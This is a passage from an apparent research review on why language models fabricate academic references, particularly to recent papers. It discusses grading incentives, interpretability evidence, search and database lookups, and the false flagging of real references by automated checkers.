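The prompts had a clearer effect. Among models with further training, 34% of answers to a bare question contained a fabricated reference. Adding a request for at least two academic citations raised this to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it to only 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. These figures include a correction for fabricated references that passed the first check. Without it, the citation request raised the rate from 32% to 57%.

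Naboulsi also trained a simple grader to compare answers by surface features, such as the number of citations and their format, without checking whether the works existed. It rated answers from the final version of OLMo 2 higher than those from the base version in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the difference almost disappeared. A grader like this would reward a longer list of references whether or not they were real.

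This makes the grading argument plausible for references but does not establish it. As Naboulsi acknowledges, ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results, and the experiment didn't change the rewards used in training. It also used no real works published after 2022, so it provides little evidence about recent literature.

A student project at Stanford, Goyal's *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, did change the reward. Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B using a program that looked up the model's references and penalised each fabricated one twice as heavily as it rewarded a real one. On 40 medical questions not used in training, the share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%.

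The scoring rule makes this result more interesting than the modest improvement suggests. Apart from a small deduction for sentences without citations, an answer in which a share p of the references was real scored

p − 2 × (1 − p) = 3p − 2

An answer with no references scored −1, so citing references scored better only if more than a third of them were real. Even after training, fewer than a quarter were real, yet the average list grew from 7.2 references to 7.7. This may be because the model almost never produced an empty list during training, so it had little chance to learn that doing so would score better.

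The model also learned to cite famous journals and landmark trials more often, and on one niche question it shifted to citing well-known papers on other subjects. Citing famous work would raise the share of references that exist on many questions, but it would help little with a request for obscure recent work. Goyal did not test references by date.

### A familiar name and the wrong paper

A different explanation is that models do learn to abstain, but a familiar name or topic can stop them from abstaining. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence for this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified copy of the model whose internal parts, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features contributed to an answer, then strengthened or suppressed those features in the original model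 to see whether the answer changed.

When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku responded that it could not confidently name one. When asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper that Karpathy did not write.

The difference seems to come from a group of "can't answer" features that is active by default whenever a user asks a question. Features associated with known people and known answers suppress this group, which lets the model respond. Batson's name did not activate those features, so the "can't answer" group stayed active. Karpathy's name weakly activated several of them, which was apparently enough for the model to start answering even though it had no correct paper to give. A famous paper from his field was then a reasonable guess.

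The interventions support this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features made Haiku invent a paper by Batson, and suppressing them strongly enough in the Karpathy case made it decline to answer. But the changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity, so the features probably explain only part of the behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

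Neither request mentioned a date, so applying the result to recent literature is speculative. A request for papers on diffusion models from the past six months combines a familiar topic with a period the model may know almost nothing about. If the topic alone suppresses the "can't answer" features, the model will start a list that it can't complete correctly. One could test this by requesting papers on the same topic from different date ranges and measuring those features.

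*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) traces errors in individual fields of a reference, such as authors or venue, to specific neurons. The study varied the topic, the number of references and the citation style, and author names were the least accurate field in every model tested. These findings may help explain how a model gets a reference wrong, but not why it gives one instead of abstaining.

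### Permission to give fewer references, or none

If the demand for references causes some of the fabrication, relaxing that demand should reduce it. In another version of the prompt, Naboulsi told the models to say plainly when they were not certain that a source existed, and not to guess. Across all twelve models, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. Fabrication fell for well-known works, obscure works and questions with no correct answer.

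However, the baseline was a bare question, not a request for a fixed number of references. Permission to abstain may have less effect when the prompt also asks for five papers.

Even without such a demand, a model that has permission not to answer can still make up an answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

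The required format may also matter. In tests unrelated to references, *PhantomFill* (2026) found that requiring a value in the output format raised the rate at which models invented answers to unanswerable items from 2% to 100%. Zhao and colleagues asked for a structured list with fixed fields, which may have made models less likely to omit an entry than in ordinary prose.

The small comparison by Davis and Mahmoud, described earlier, included two newer chatbots, Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. Invalid references increased under stricter requirements, so they concluded that errors depend on the structure of the task, not only on the difficulty of the topic. But looser prompts led to more unsupported claims, so a user who stops requiring references may get fewer fabricated papers and still have to check the text. The study did not test requests for recent work separately.

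Some models abstain without being told they may. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 abstained about half the time, but 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely abstained, and 13.0% of its references were fabricated. Opus 4.8 therefore did not reliably abstain when it would otherwise have invented a paper, and it may have declined some questions it could have answered.

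A direct test for recent literature would reuse the 144 windows and change only the number of references required, from "exactly five" to "up to five, or none if you know of none". If Sonnet still gave most of its 86 confirmed papers but left out most of the others, the fixed number would be responsible for much of the fabrication. If it still filled every list, the cause would more likely be its training or a failure to detect gaps in its knowledge.

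## Papers published after the cutoff, with web search switched on

Web search can find papers published after a model's training cutoff, so it should remove one proposed cause of fabricated references. It does help models find papers. In an early test, *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) showed models 130 excerpts from machine-learning papers and asked which paper each one cited. They excluded every excerpt that GPT-4o could solve from memory. When GPT-4o could search for papers and read them, it solved 35.3% of the excerpts. Human experts, given at most two minutes per excerpt, solved 69.7% of a sample.

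A model that finds the right paper still has to write down its details correctly. Xu and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from switching search on, but their models may not have searched. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested models that did search, and their test included a group of very recent papers.

### Asking for the record of a named paper

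Rao and Callison-Burch chose 931 real papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each paper and asked for its BibTeX record, a structured list of details that software turns into a formatted reference. The models had their developers' search tools and used them for 97.4% of the records overall.

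The papers came in three groups:

- 393 popular papers from 2010 to 2022, the most cited in their fields, with a median citation count between 500 (quantum computing) and 3,567 (medicine).
- 347 little-cited papers from 2015 to 2025, in the bottom quarter for their journal or conference, with medians between 0 and 7.
- 191 recent papers from 2025 and 2026, with a median of 0 in every field except artificial intelligence, where it was 22.

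The researchers scored up to nine fields per record: publication type, author, title, year, journal or conference, volume, issue, pages and DOI. If a paper had both a preprint and a published version, details from either counted as correct.

The test measures how well a model describes a real paper that the user has named. It can't show whether search stops a model from inventing papers when someone asks for five recent ones. Across all groups, 83.6% of the fields were correct, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were fabricated and 1.0% belonged to a different paper. Only 50.9% of the records were correct in every field.

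Some fields may be missing because the model abstained. Every BibTeX record begins with the publication type, which was correct in 91.1% of cases and fabricated in 3.7%. Most of the other 5%, or about 145 responses, therefore probably contained no usable record. These would account for about half of all the missing fields. Reporting that a paper can't be found is reasonable, but under this scoring it counts the same as leaving out every detail.

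### Obscure papers and new papers

If search fully made up for gaps in memory, accuracy would be about the same in all three groups. For two of the models, it was far from that:

| Correct fields | Popular | Little-cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 86.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.4% | 77.8% | 54.7% |
| All three | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

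The little-cited group helps to separate obscurity from newness. Its papers have about as few citations as the recent ones, but most have been online for years. Accuracy fell by 10.7 percentage points from popular to little-cited papers, which roughly measures the effect of obscurity. It fell by another 17.0 points from little-cited to recent papers, and having few citations can't explain much of that drop. The separation isn't perfect, because the little-cited group also contains some papers from 2025.

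Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on parametric memory even when they can search. GPT-5 provides some direct evidence, since it skipped the search for 49 papers, 48 of them popular, and still got 85.1% of the fields right. The gap between popular and new papers is weaker evidence, because popular papers are also easier to search for. Many web pages repeat their details, while a new paper may have only one page, which the search tool may not find. The experiment had no matching run with search switched off, and the developers' tools don't show whether a model copied a field from a page or wrote it from memory.

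The differences between models suggest that the quality of the search matters a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the latest cutoff of the three, so its training data should cover recent papers best, yet it did no better on them than GPT-5. Gemini, which uses Google's search engine, lost only 9.7 points between popular and recent papers. Consulting more sources didn't seem to help much. GPT-5 consulted about 65 sources for a typical recent paper, while Gemini's median across all papers was eight.

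### Which details go wrong

On recent papers, page numbers were right 41.4% of the time, DOIs 52.2% and volume numbers 57.2%. On popular papers, all three were right about 90% of the time or more. Some of the gap may exist because journal articles often appear online before they have a volume or page numbers.

Authors and titles were correct more often, at 79.8% and 71.6%, but the prompt had supplied the title and the first author, and only the first author's surname had to match. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, author accuracy on recent papers fell to 68.2%. The overall figure of 65.0% is therefore somewhat inflated. A simple average of the other seven fields is about 60%.

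Of the faulty records, 65.2% had only one or two wrong fields. For example, Gemini gave the right title, authors, year and conference for "Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks", but listed pages 539–547 instead of 548–556. The range is the right length but starts nine pages too early, which looks more like imperfect recall than a copying error.

A model occasionally described the wrong paper. When asked about a 2016 conference abstract on urinary tract cancer, GPT-5 returned a journal article on the same disease, published the same year by the same first author. Only 14 of the 1,372 faulty records were clear cases of this error. It is harder to notice than a wrong page number because every detail can match a real publication.

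### From 2025 to 2026

GPT-5 got 59.7% of the fields right for artificial intelligence papers from 2025, but only 34.6% for those from 2026. OpenAI gives October 2024 as its cutoff, so both sets came out after its training data ended. If the only problem were that GPT-5 had never seen the papers, it should have done about equally badly on both.

The main difference is how long the papers had been available to search tools. Indexing lag is the delay between a paper's publication and its appearance in databases and search engines. *HALLMARK* (2026) puts this lag at weeks to months for new preprints in three large bibliographic databases. Rao and Callison-Burch added 2025 papers to their recent group in artificial intelligence because most 2026 conference papers were not yet in their source database in March 2026. Claude and Gemini also did worse on the 2026 papers than on the 2025 ones, as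 one would expect if the newest papers are harder to find.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 learned something about these papers in training, since a conference paper from early 2025 may have been online as a preprint before October 2024. But a preprint would mostly have taught it the title and authors, and the prompt already gave the title and first author. The preprint would not have contained the page numbers or DOI of the later conference version. Indexing lag therefore remains the better explanation, although the size of the drop is uncertain because the recent group in artificial intelligence has only 49 papers.

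With web search, a model may easily find a year-old paper but struggle to find one from last month, even if both were published after its training cutoff. Without search, neither paper would be available to it.

### Correcting the record from a database

A model that has found the right paper could copy its bibliographic record instead of writing one. Rao and Callison-Burch built a small tool, clibib, that fetches records through a server run for Zotero, a free program for managing references. The server draws on databases of details supplied by publishers. A DOI leads to exactly one record, and no language model helps write it.

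The more successful version of the repair worked as follows:

1. The model searched the web and wrote a record, as in the main test.
2. A program looked the paper up by its web address, its DOI or, failing those, its title.
3. The program compared the two titles. If they had too few words in common, it kept the model's record.
4. Otherwise, the model received both records, with search switched off. It had to use the database's value for each field if the papers were the same, and keep its own value only where the database had none.

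After the revision, the share of fully correct records rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the share of correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5%. The revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct.

However, the program in step 2 took the address or DOI from the experiment's data about the paper, not from the model's answer. Most people who ask a chatbot for a reference don't have the DOI, and those who do can export the record without using a model. The 78.3% therefore applies to cases where someone has already identified the correct paper. The tool also used the same Zotero server that supplied many of the test's correct answers, which may have raised the score. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the gain was larger in fields where they had checked answers against other databases. That is reassuring, but those checks did not cover every paper.

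A simpler version is closer to ordinary use. GPT-5 and Claude had to find the DOI or web address themselves, call the tool and return the result, all in one conversation. Rao and Callison-Burch break down the gains by group only for this version:

| Correct fields, GPT-5 and Claude | Before | After | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 92.5% | 94.3% | 24% |
| Little-cited | 79.6% | 87.0% | 36% |
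| Recent | 55.8% | 60.4% | 10% |

The tool removed the smallest share of errors for recent papers, which had the most errors to begin with. Indexing lag is part of the reason, since 14.7% of lookups for recent papers returned nothing, compared with 9.2% for little-cited ones. But almost 40% of the fields for recent papers were still wrong, so failed lookups can't explain all of the errors. A lookup also counted as successful if it returned any valid record, so some apparent successes may be title searches that returned a similar paper because the database didn't yet contain the right one.

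Accuracy also depends on whether the model or software writes the final record. Rao and Callison-Burch describe an experiment by Stefan Szeider in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions. With web search alone, 28.2% of its records were perfect, compared with 82.7% when it searched a computer science database and software exported the record directly. When the model retyped the database's record, it dropped the DOI, volume and pages 36.5% of the time.

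Topaz and colleagues, who tested models without search, similarly argue that a database should supply the full record, because a model can identify a paper and still misdescribe it. In their test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named a real paper with a working identifier in about 77% of responses. Opus listed the authors correctly in 78.7% of those cases, but Sonnet did so in only 28.7%.

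### Dead links and invented links

Chatbots with search often cite a web address instead of a full reference. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Callison-Burch and Eric Wong examined whether such addresses exist. They used the answers that eight models with search and two research agents gave to 100 research questions. Research agents search repeatedly and write long reports.

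A program requested each of about 23,000 cited addresses. If a page failed to load, the program looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed, so the researchers classed the link as dead. If the archive had no copy, they classed the address as invented. They did not count pages that refused access, because publishers often block automated requests.

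Depending on the system, between 5.4% and 18.5% of links failed to load, and between 3.0% and 13.3% counted as invented. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's research agent failed, but most of those had archived copies, so the agent had probably found real pages that later disappeared. For four other OpenAI models, every link that failed counted as invented.

Of the links supplied by the two research agents, 10.7% were invented, compared with 4.8% for the models with search. This does not show that research agents are worse in general, because almost three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight models.

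The archive test can mistake real addresses for invented ones, especially for recent papers. The Wayback Machine doesn't save every page, and it is less likely to have saved a new paper's page than an old one's. If an unsaved page moves or disappears, the test counts its address as invented. The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds, but this error pushes the rates up.

Later evidence suggests the problem is serious. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated by 613 people. ChatGPT had cited 3,277 addresses that counted as invented, about 2% of its total. But its search tool had returned 3,190 of them, so ChatGPT had not made those up. The pages may have vanished before the archive saved them, or the search tool may have supplied bad addresses.

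In a further experiment, Rao, Callison-Burch and Wong gave three models a tool for running the archive test on their own links while answering 435 questions. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction.

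### Newer models

URLs cited by newer models rarely fail the archive test. In controlled runs by Amani and colleagues, 1 of the 534 URLs cited by GPT-5.3 counted as invented, as did 6 of Grok-4.3's 4,406 and 121 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 6,790. All 121 had come from Claude's search tool.

Search can only help if the model uses it. Rao and Callison-Burch forced the search tools on, but Amani and colleagues let the models decide. Given the same 1,000 everyday prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 and GPT-5.3 on 140. Requests for references would probably trigger searches more often, since ChatGPT's search tool instructions reportedly list requests for sources as a reason to use it. Searching didn't always make the answers more accurate. On the prompts for which each model had chosen to search, GPT-5.3's average score for factual accuracy was higher with search than without it (3.50 against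 2.81 out of 5), but Claude's was slightly lower (3.29 against 3.41).

A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports and used another model to compare the claims with the cited pages. For the 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's commercial range, at least 94% of links worked, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The method may be a little harsh, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it.

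Models supported a smaller share of their claims when they could search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Verified Misguidance* that 30.6% of 761,495 citations from ten models with search misrepresented the page they cited. The rate for individual models ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%.

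Bibliographic details have become more accurate in at least one small test. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Pro 5.5 produced 44 references for one physics project, with every bibliographic field correct. Three systems from mid-2025 had made errors in the details of 408 real papers, but those errors were spread across eight projects, so the comparison is loose.

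*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared reviews by Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's NotebookLM with a set of 102 articles. Two of the search reports gave wrong titles for real articles, and some page numbers were also wrong. One NotebookLM search, which the researchers excluded from the comparison, reported an article that does not exist, with a DOI that belonged to an unrelated paper.

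## Real recent papers judged to be fabricated

A model that has never seen a recent paper can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real reference as fabricated. This matters because authors and conferences now use language models to check reference lists. These errors are also relevant to why models fabricate references. A model that only judges a reference isn't asked to supply a set number of papers, so that demand can't explain its errors.

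### 300 real references and 148 false ones

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger tested how well models and programs check references. Their main set contains mostly machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023. Without a search tool, each model saw one reference at a time and labelled it valid, hallucinated or uncertain.

For a test on newer work, they took 300 real references dated 2024 or 2025 from DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and added 148 false ones made by altering real records. Some of the false references cite works that don't exist, while others cite real works with the wrong authors, a slightly changed title or a DOI that leads nowhere.

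GPT-5.1's false positive rate, the share of real references it wrongly flagged, was 41.1% on the older papers and 75.9% on the newer ones. Most other models also got worse:

| Model | Training cutoff used in *HALLMARK* | False positives, 2021–2023 | False positives, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 or earlier | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 or earlier | 12.7% | 12.0% |
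| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 or earlier | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% |

GPT-5.1 also caught more of the false references in the newer set (95.8%, up from 83.7%), but only because it flagged nearly every reference. About 38% of its flags were correct, compared with the 33% that would have been correct if it had flagged them all, since a third of the newer set was false.

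The results by year fit the distinction between papers thinly covered in the training data and papers absent from it. GPT-5.1 flagged 56.2% of the real references from 2024, the year its training data ended, and 99.3% (138 of 139) of those from 2025.

Besides missing papers, that last figure may reflect a mistake about the date. Kim and colleagues sent no system prompt that could have given GPT-5.1 the date, so it may have placed the present near the end of its training data and treated 2025 as the future. Rerunning the test with the date stated would show how much this matters.

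A later training cutoff helps models recognize recent papers, but not reliably. GPT-5.4's training data covers all of 2024, yet the model flagged 28.0% of the real references from that year as fabricated. Qwen3-235B has a later cutoff than Gemini 2.5 Pro but flagged more than three times as many real references in the newer set.

### Better judgement or better memory

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did about as well on the newer papers as on the older ones. They may be better at recognising that an unfamiliar paper can be real, or the papers may have been in their training data, since both models have late cutoffs and DBLP's records are public.

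Kim and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations. The problem is worse for Sonnet than their table suggests, because its training data runs to January 2026 and could include all 300 papers.

They tried to separate memory from judgement with 150 of the real papers. They gave each model a paper's title and year, asked for the authors and venue, and counted the paper as recalled if the surnames the model gave overlapped enough with the true list. The model judged the full reference separately.

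GPT-5.1 recalled none of the papers and judged 92% of them to be fabricated. Opus recalled 29%. It accepted 91% of those and 84% of the rest, so its low false positive rate doesn't seem to depend much on remembering the authors. Sonnet recalled 10% and accepted 87% of those, but it accepted only 50% of the papers it couldn't recall and was unsure about another 24%.

The results for Opus suggest that it has better judgement, but recognising a reference is easier than reciting its authors, so a model might find a complete reference familiar even if it can't produce five names from the title. Kim and colleagues accept that their test can underestimate memory. Opus may also just be more lenient, since it missed 28% of the false references in the newer set, compared with 18% for Sonnet.

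DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from another company, gave a similar result. On a sample of the newer set, it flagged 36% of the real references, against 29% for Sonnet and 93% for GPT-5.1. But it also has a late training cutoff, so this doesn't rule out memory either. A cleaner test would use papers that first appeared after every model's cutoff.

The exact percentages are uncertain because they varied with the test date and the wording of the prompt. The 12.0% and 7.3% for the Claude models come from May 2026. When Kim and colleagues retested Sonnet on the newer set in July, its false positive rate was 18.6%, apparently because the service behind the model's name had changed. Rewording the prompt shifted false positive rates by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly changed the models' ranking.

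### How often a flag is right

In a real reference list, false references are much rarer than in this test, which makes false positives more damaging. If p is the share of references that are false, Bayes' rule gives

share of flags that are correct = (detection rate × p) / (detection rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

Suppose a conference checks 10,000 references, of which 2% are false, and GPT-5.1 catches 83.7% of the false ones. Its two false positive rates then give:

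| | At 41.1% | At 75.9% |
|---|---|---|
| False references flagged | 167 | 167 |
| Real references flagged | 4,028 | 7,438 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 4.0% | 2.2% |

At the lower rate, about one flag in 25 is correct. At the higher rate, it is about one in 45.

The example holds the detection rate constant to isolate the effect of false positives. At GPT-5.1's actual detection rate of 95.8% on newer papers, 2.5% of its flags would be correct. On references dated 2025, it flagged all the false ones and all but one of the real ones, so 2.0% of its flags would be correct, the same share as picking references at random.

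The two Claude models would do better, but given each model's own detection rate on the newer set, only about 12% of Sonnet's flags and 17% of Opus's would be correct.

A fabrication rate of 2% is probably too high for good conferences. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked accepted papers from four leading computer science conferences and found that usually less than 1% of references were fabricated or had badly wrong author lists. At 1%, the shares for GPT-5.1 in the table fall to 2.0% and 1.1%. But the rate may be higher among recent references if authors include references from models that fabricate recent work most often.

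### Reminding a model of its cutoff

A model that mistakes unfamiliar papers for invented ones might do better if told to expect some. Kim and colleagues told the model in the prompt that its training data had a cutoff. They instructed it to answer "uncertain" instead of guessing if the reference might be later than the cutoff or if it couldn't recall the paper with confidence.

The four models they tested reacted very differently:

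| Model | False positives on newer papers, before → after | "Uncertain" on newer set, after | "Uncertain" on older set, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% → 0.0% | 94.4% | 0.0% → 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% → 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.2% → 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% → 47.0% | 19.2% | 1.2% → 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% → 9.7% | 48.9% | 3.3% → 8.7% |

GPT-5.1's false positive rate of zero is less impressive than it looks, because it excludes every "uncertain" answer. The model gave a verdict on only about 25 of the 448 references. It also abstained on more than half of the older ones, published well before its cutoff.

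Sonnet abstained much more selectively, on 48.9% of the newer set and 8.7% of the older one. Someone would still have to check about half of the newer references by hand.

GPT-5.1 may have been cautious partly because it was following the note's instruction to answer "uncertain" whenever it couldn't confidently recall the paper. In the memory test, it recalled none of the papers. The note also didn't include the cutoff, so the model had to work out which papers were too new. A note that gave both the cutoff and the current date, without the condition about recall, would better test whether models can allow for missing knowledge.

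How readily a model abstains also depends on the task. In *LLMLagBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer 99% of questions about news from after its knowledge dropped off. When judging references, it rarely abstained, even with the reminder.

### When a database lacks the paper

Looking up a reference won't always confirm that a new paper is real, because one database may list it while another does not. Crossref and OpenAlex, for example, may not list a new preprint yet because of indexing lag. According to *HALLMARK*, the preprint server arXiv lists its own preprints immediately, but not the versions that conferences or journals publish later.

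Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.1 up to five lookups per reference in several databases. On the older papers, it caught more of the false references (96.7%, up from 83.7%) but also wrongly flagged more of the real ones (47.8%, up from 41.1%). It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match.

To find out how much that habit matters, they took the language model out and applied three fixed rules to the same search results from Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv:

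| Flag a reference if | Real references flagged | False references caught |
|---|---|---|
| any database lacks it | 72.9% | 83.5% |
| fewer than half confirm it | 20.1% | 41.7% |
| all three lack it | 4.9% | 25.1% |

Requiring a paper to be missing from all three databases before judging it fabricated cut false positives by a factor of about 15. If each database independently lacked 35% of real papers, for example, about 73% would be missing from at least one database but only 4% from all three.

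The stricter rule also missed three quarters of the false references. Many of these had a real paper's title but changed another detail, so a title search finds the real paper. A better rule would also flag references whose details contradict the record. *HALLMARK*'s own program, bibtex-updater, does this and caught 82.0% of the false references with a false positive rate of 5.1%. However, Kim and colleagues developed it alongside the test and treat its score as an upper bound.

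These results come mostly from papers that were several years old. Agreement between databases should help less with very new papers, because all the databases may lack them. If each of the three databases lacked 90% of last week's papers, 73% would be missing from all three, even if the gaps were independent.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five other checkers on 71 real and 33 problematic references. The checkers each wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the real ones, partly because of gaps in the databases and errors in extracting references from PDF files.

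Such errors can inflate estimates of fabrication. İlter originally reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be resolved, and took this as evidence of widespread fabrication. In a new version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) rechecked the same papers without treating a failed lookup as proof that a work didn't exist. None of the 939 citations behind the original figure was fabricated. The new audit did find 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), most of them in papers from which the first program had extracted no citations.

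A more forgiving search can avoid most of these mistakes. The program that Xu and colleagues used in their generation experiment also searches the web. In their audit of published conference papers, it flagged only 2,530 of about 2.2 million references. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking the flagged references and confirmed that 739 of them, or 29%, were invalid. Another 1,301 were real papers, and 490 were sources such as websites. Most flags were still wrong, but a far larger share were right than in the GPT-5.1 example.

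### Thirteen models as judges

Xu and colleagues also asked the thirteen models from their generation experiment to judge 100 references from that audit, half valid and half invalid. The models got 38% right on average, when guessing would give 50%. They accepted 30% of the valid references and rejected 46% of the invalid ones. The most accurate model, ERNIE, got 56% right. It rejected all 50 invalid references, but also 44 of the 50 valid ones.

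A model that knew nothing about the papers should get about half of them right, however often it judged papers to be fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4 got only 27 of the 100 right, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of references might explain it. If the valid ones came from the 1,301 real papers that the program had failed to find, they would be unusually obscure or badly formatted. Some of the invalid ones were garbled references to real works, which a model might well recognise. Unclear answers may also have been counted as wrong. Either way, the 38% is an unreliable estimate of how models would do on an ordinary reference list. It is also a poor guide to how they would do on recent papers, since the result isn't broken down by year.

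A larger test suggests that a model can wrongly flag real references as fabricated far more often when they come from manuscripts than when they come from clean bibliographic records. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both kinds. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references from bibliographic collections but 1,380 of the 2,889 (48%) from manuscripts, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. The references from manuscripts may be newer, more obscure or less consistently formatted.

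### Checking submissions at ICLR 2026

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, ran an automated checker on the submissions for its 2026 meeting. The program extracted each paper's references and searched for them in several databases and on the web. ICLR (2026) reports a "significant false positive rate". In one false positive, the citing authors had translated a paper's non-English title into English.

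The organisers therefore had people check the references that the program flagged. Area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee groups of papers, looked at them first, and the program chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references. If they confirmed a fabricated reference, ICLR rejected the paper without further review, but the authors could appeal.

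ICLR gives no false positive rate, but even a low one would be a burden. The conference received 19,525 submissions. If each had about 39 references, like the conference papers that Xu and colleagues audited, there would be roughly 760,000 references in total. A false positive rate of 5% would produce about 38,000 wrong flags. At the pace of Xu's sixteen assistants, checking those flags would take about 15 months.

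ACL, a leading conference on language technology, also had senior organisers review every reference its software flagged. It then rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted for 2026. Penalties like these make a false positive more serious, and Badalova and Mayr note that arXiv has also begun to respond more strictly to fabricated references.

### Inventing a paper and rejecting a real one

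The same gap in parametric memory can lead a model to invent a recent paper or reject a real one. When asked for a paper missing from its memory, a model may make up a plausible one, and when asked whether such a paper exists, it may answer no. In both cases, it gives a definite answer when it should express uncertainty. In the *HALLMARK* test, GPT-5.1 could label references as uncertain, but without the reminder it did so for only 9 of the 448 newer ones.

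The judging test has an advantage as evidence about training data over the experiments in which models had to write references, because the task is the same for old and new papers. The fall in performance therefore can't come from asking for a fixed number of references or restricting their dates. This result supports the idea that models lack knowledge of recent papers, although confusion about the current date could account for some of the fall. The test doesn't show how often that lack of knowledge leads a model to invent a reference.

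An invented reference sends readers looking for a paper that doesn't exist, while a false positive can keep honest authors from publishing or lead them to delete a real source. References to new papers are the most likely to be deleted this way, and those papers already have few citations.

Wrongly rejecting a real reference is also easier to correct than accepting an invented one, because a copy of the paper is enough to show that it's real, while a failed search doesn't prove that a very recent paper is invented. Asking a second model that can't search may not help either. Given a list of five real and five invented papers from 2025, GPT-5.1 would probably reject all ten.

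## Invented recent references in a published medical article

A person with access to a journal can check whether a paper appeared in it by looking at the issue's contents, which a model without search can't do. Jessica Waite, a librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England, did this after a psychologist there couldn't find two papers cited in a medical article. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers errors and misconduct in research, reported the case in March 2026. Waite called the two "recent references, which usually we have no problem finding". She looked in the journal issues where they should have been and found completely different articles. She then searched for the other references and found that 12 of the article's 14 references did not exist.

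*Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal, published the article, *From Surgery to Strength*, in May 2025. It is about mental health care for people with an ileostomy, a surgical opening that diverts the small intestine through the abdomen. Its sole author is Marie Atallah, a psychologist at Sutter Health in San Francisco. Retraction Watch does not give the years on the 12 invented references, so the only evidence that any were recent is Waite's description of two of them.

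### The author's and publisher's accounts

Atallah acknowledged the false references and told Retraction Watch that she had submitted the wrong draft. She had worked on the paper for five years, kept her sources in a reference manager and used various tools for drafting, including AI. Each time she refined the draft, nonexistent references appeared. She deleted some and kept others to check later, in case they were real but hard to find. She also said that a brain injury from a car accident affects her attention to detail, which she offered as context and not as an excuse.

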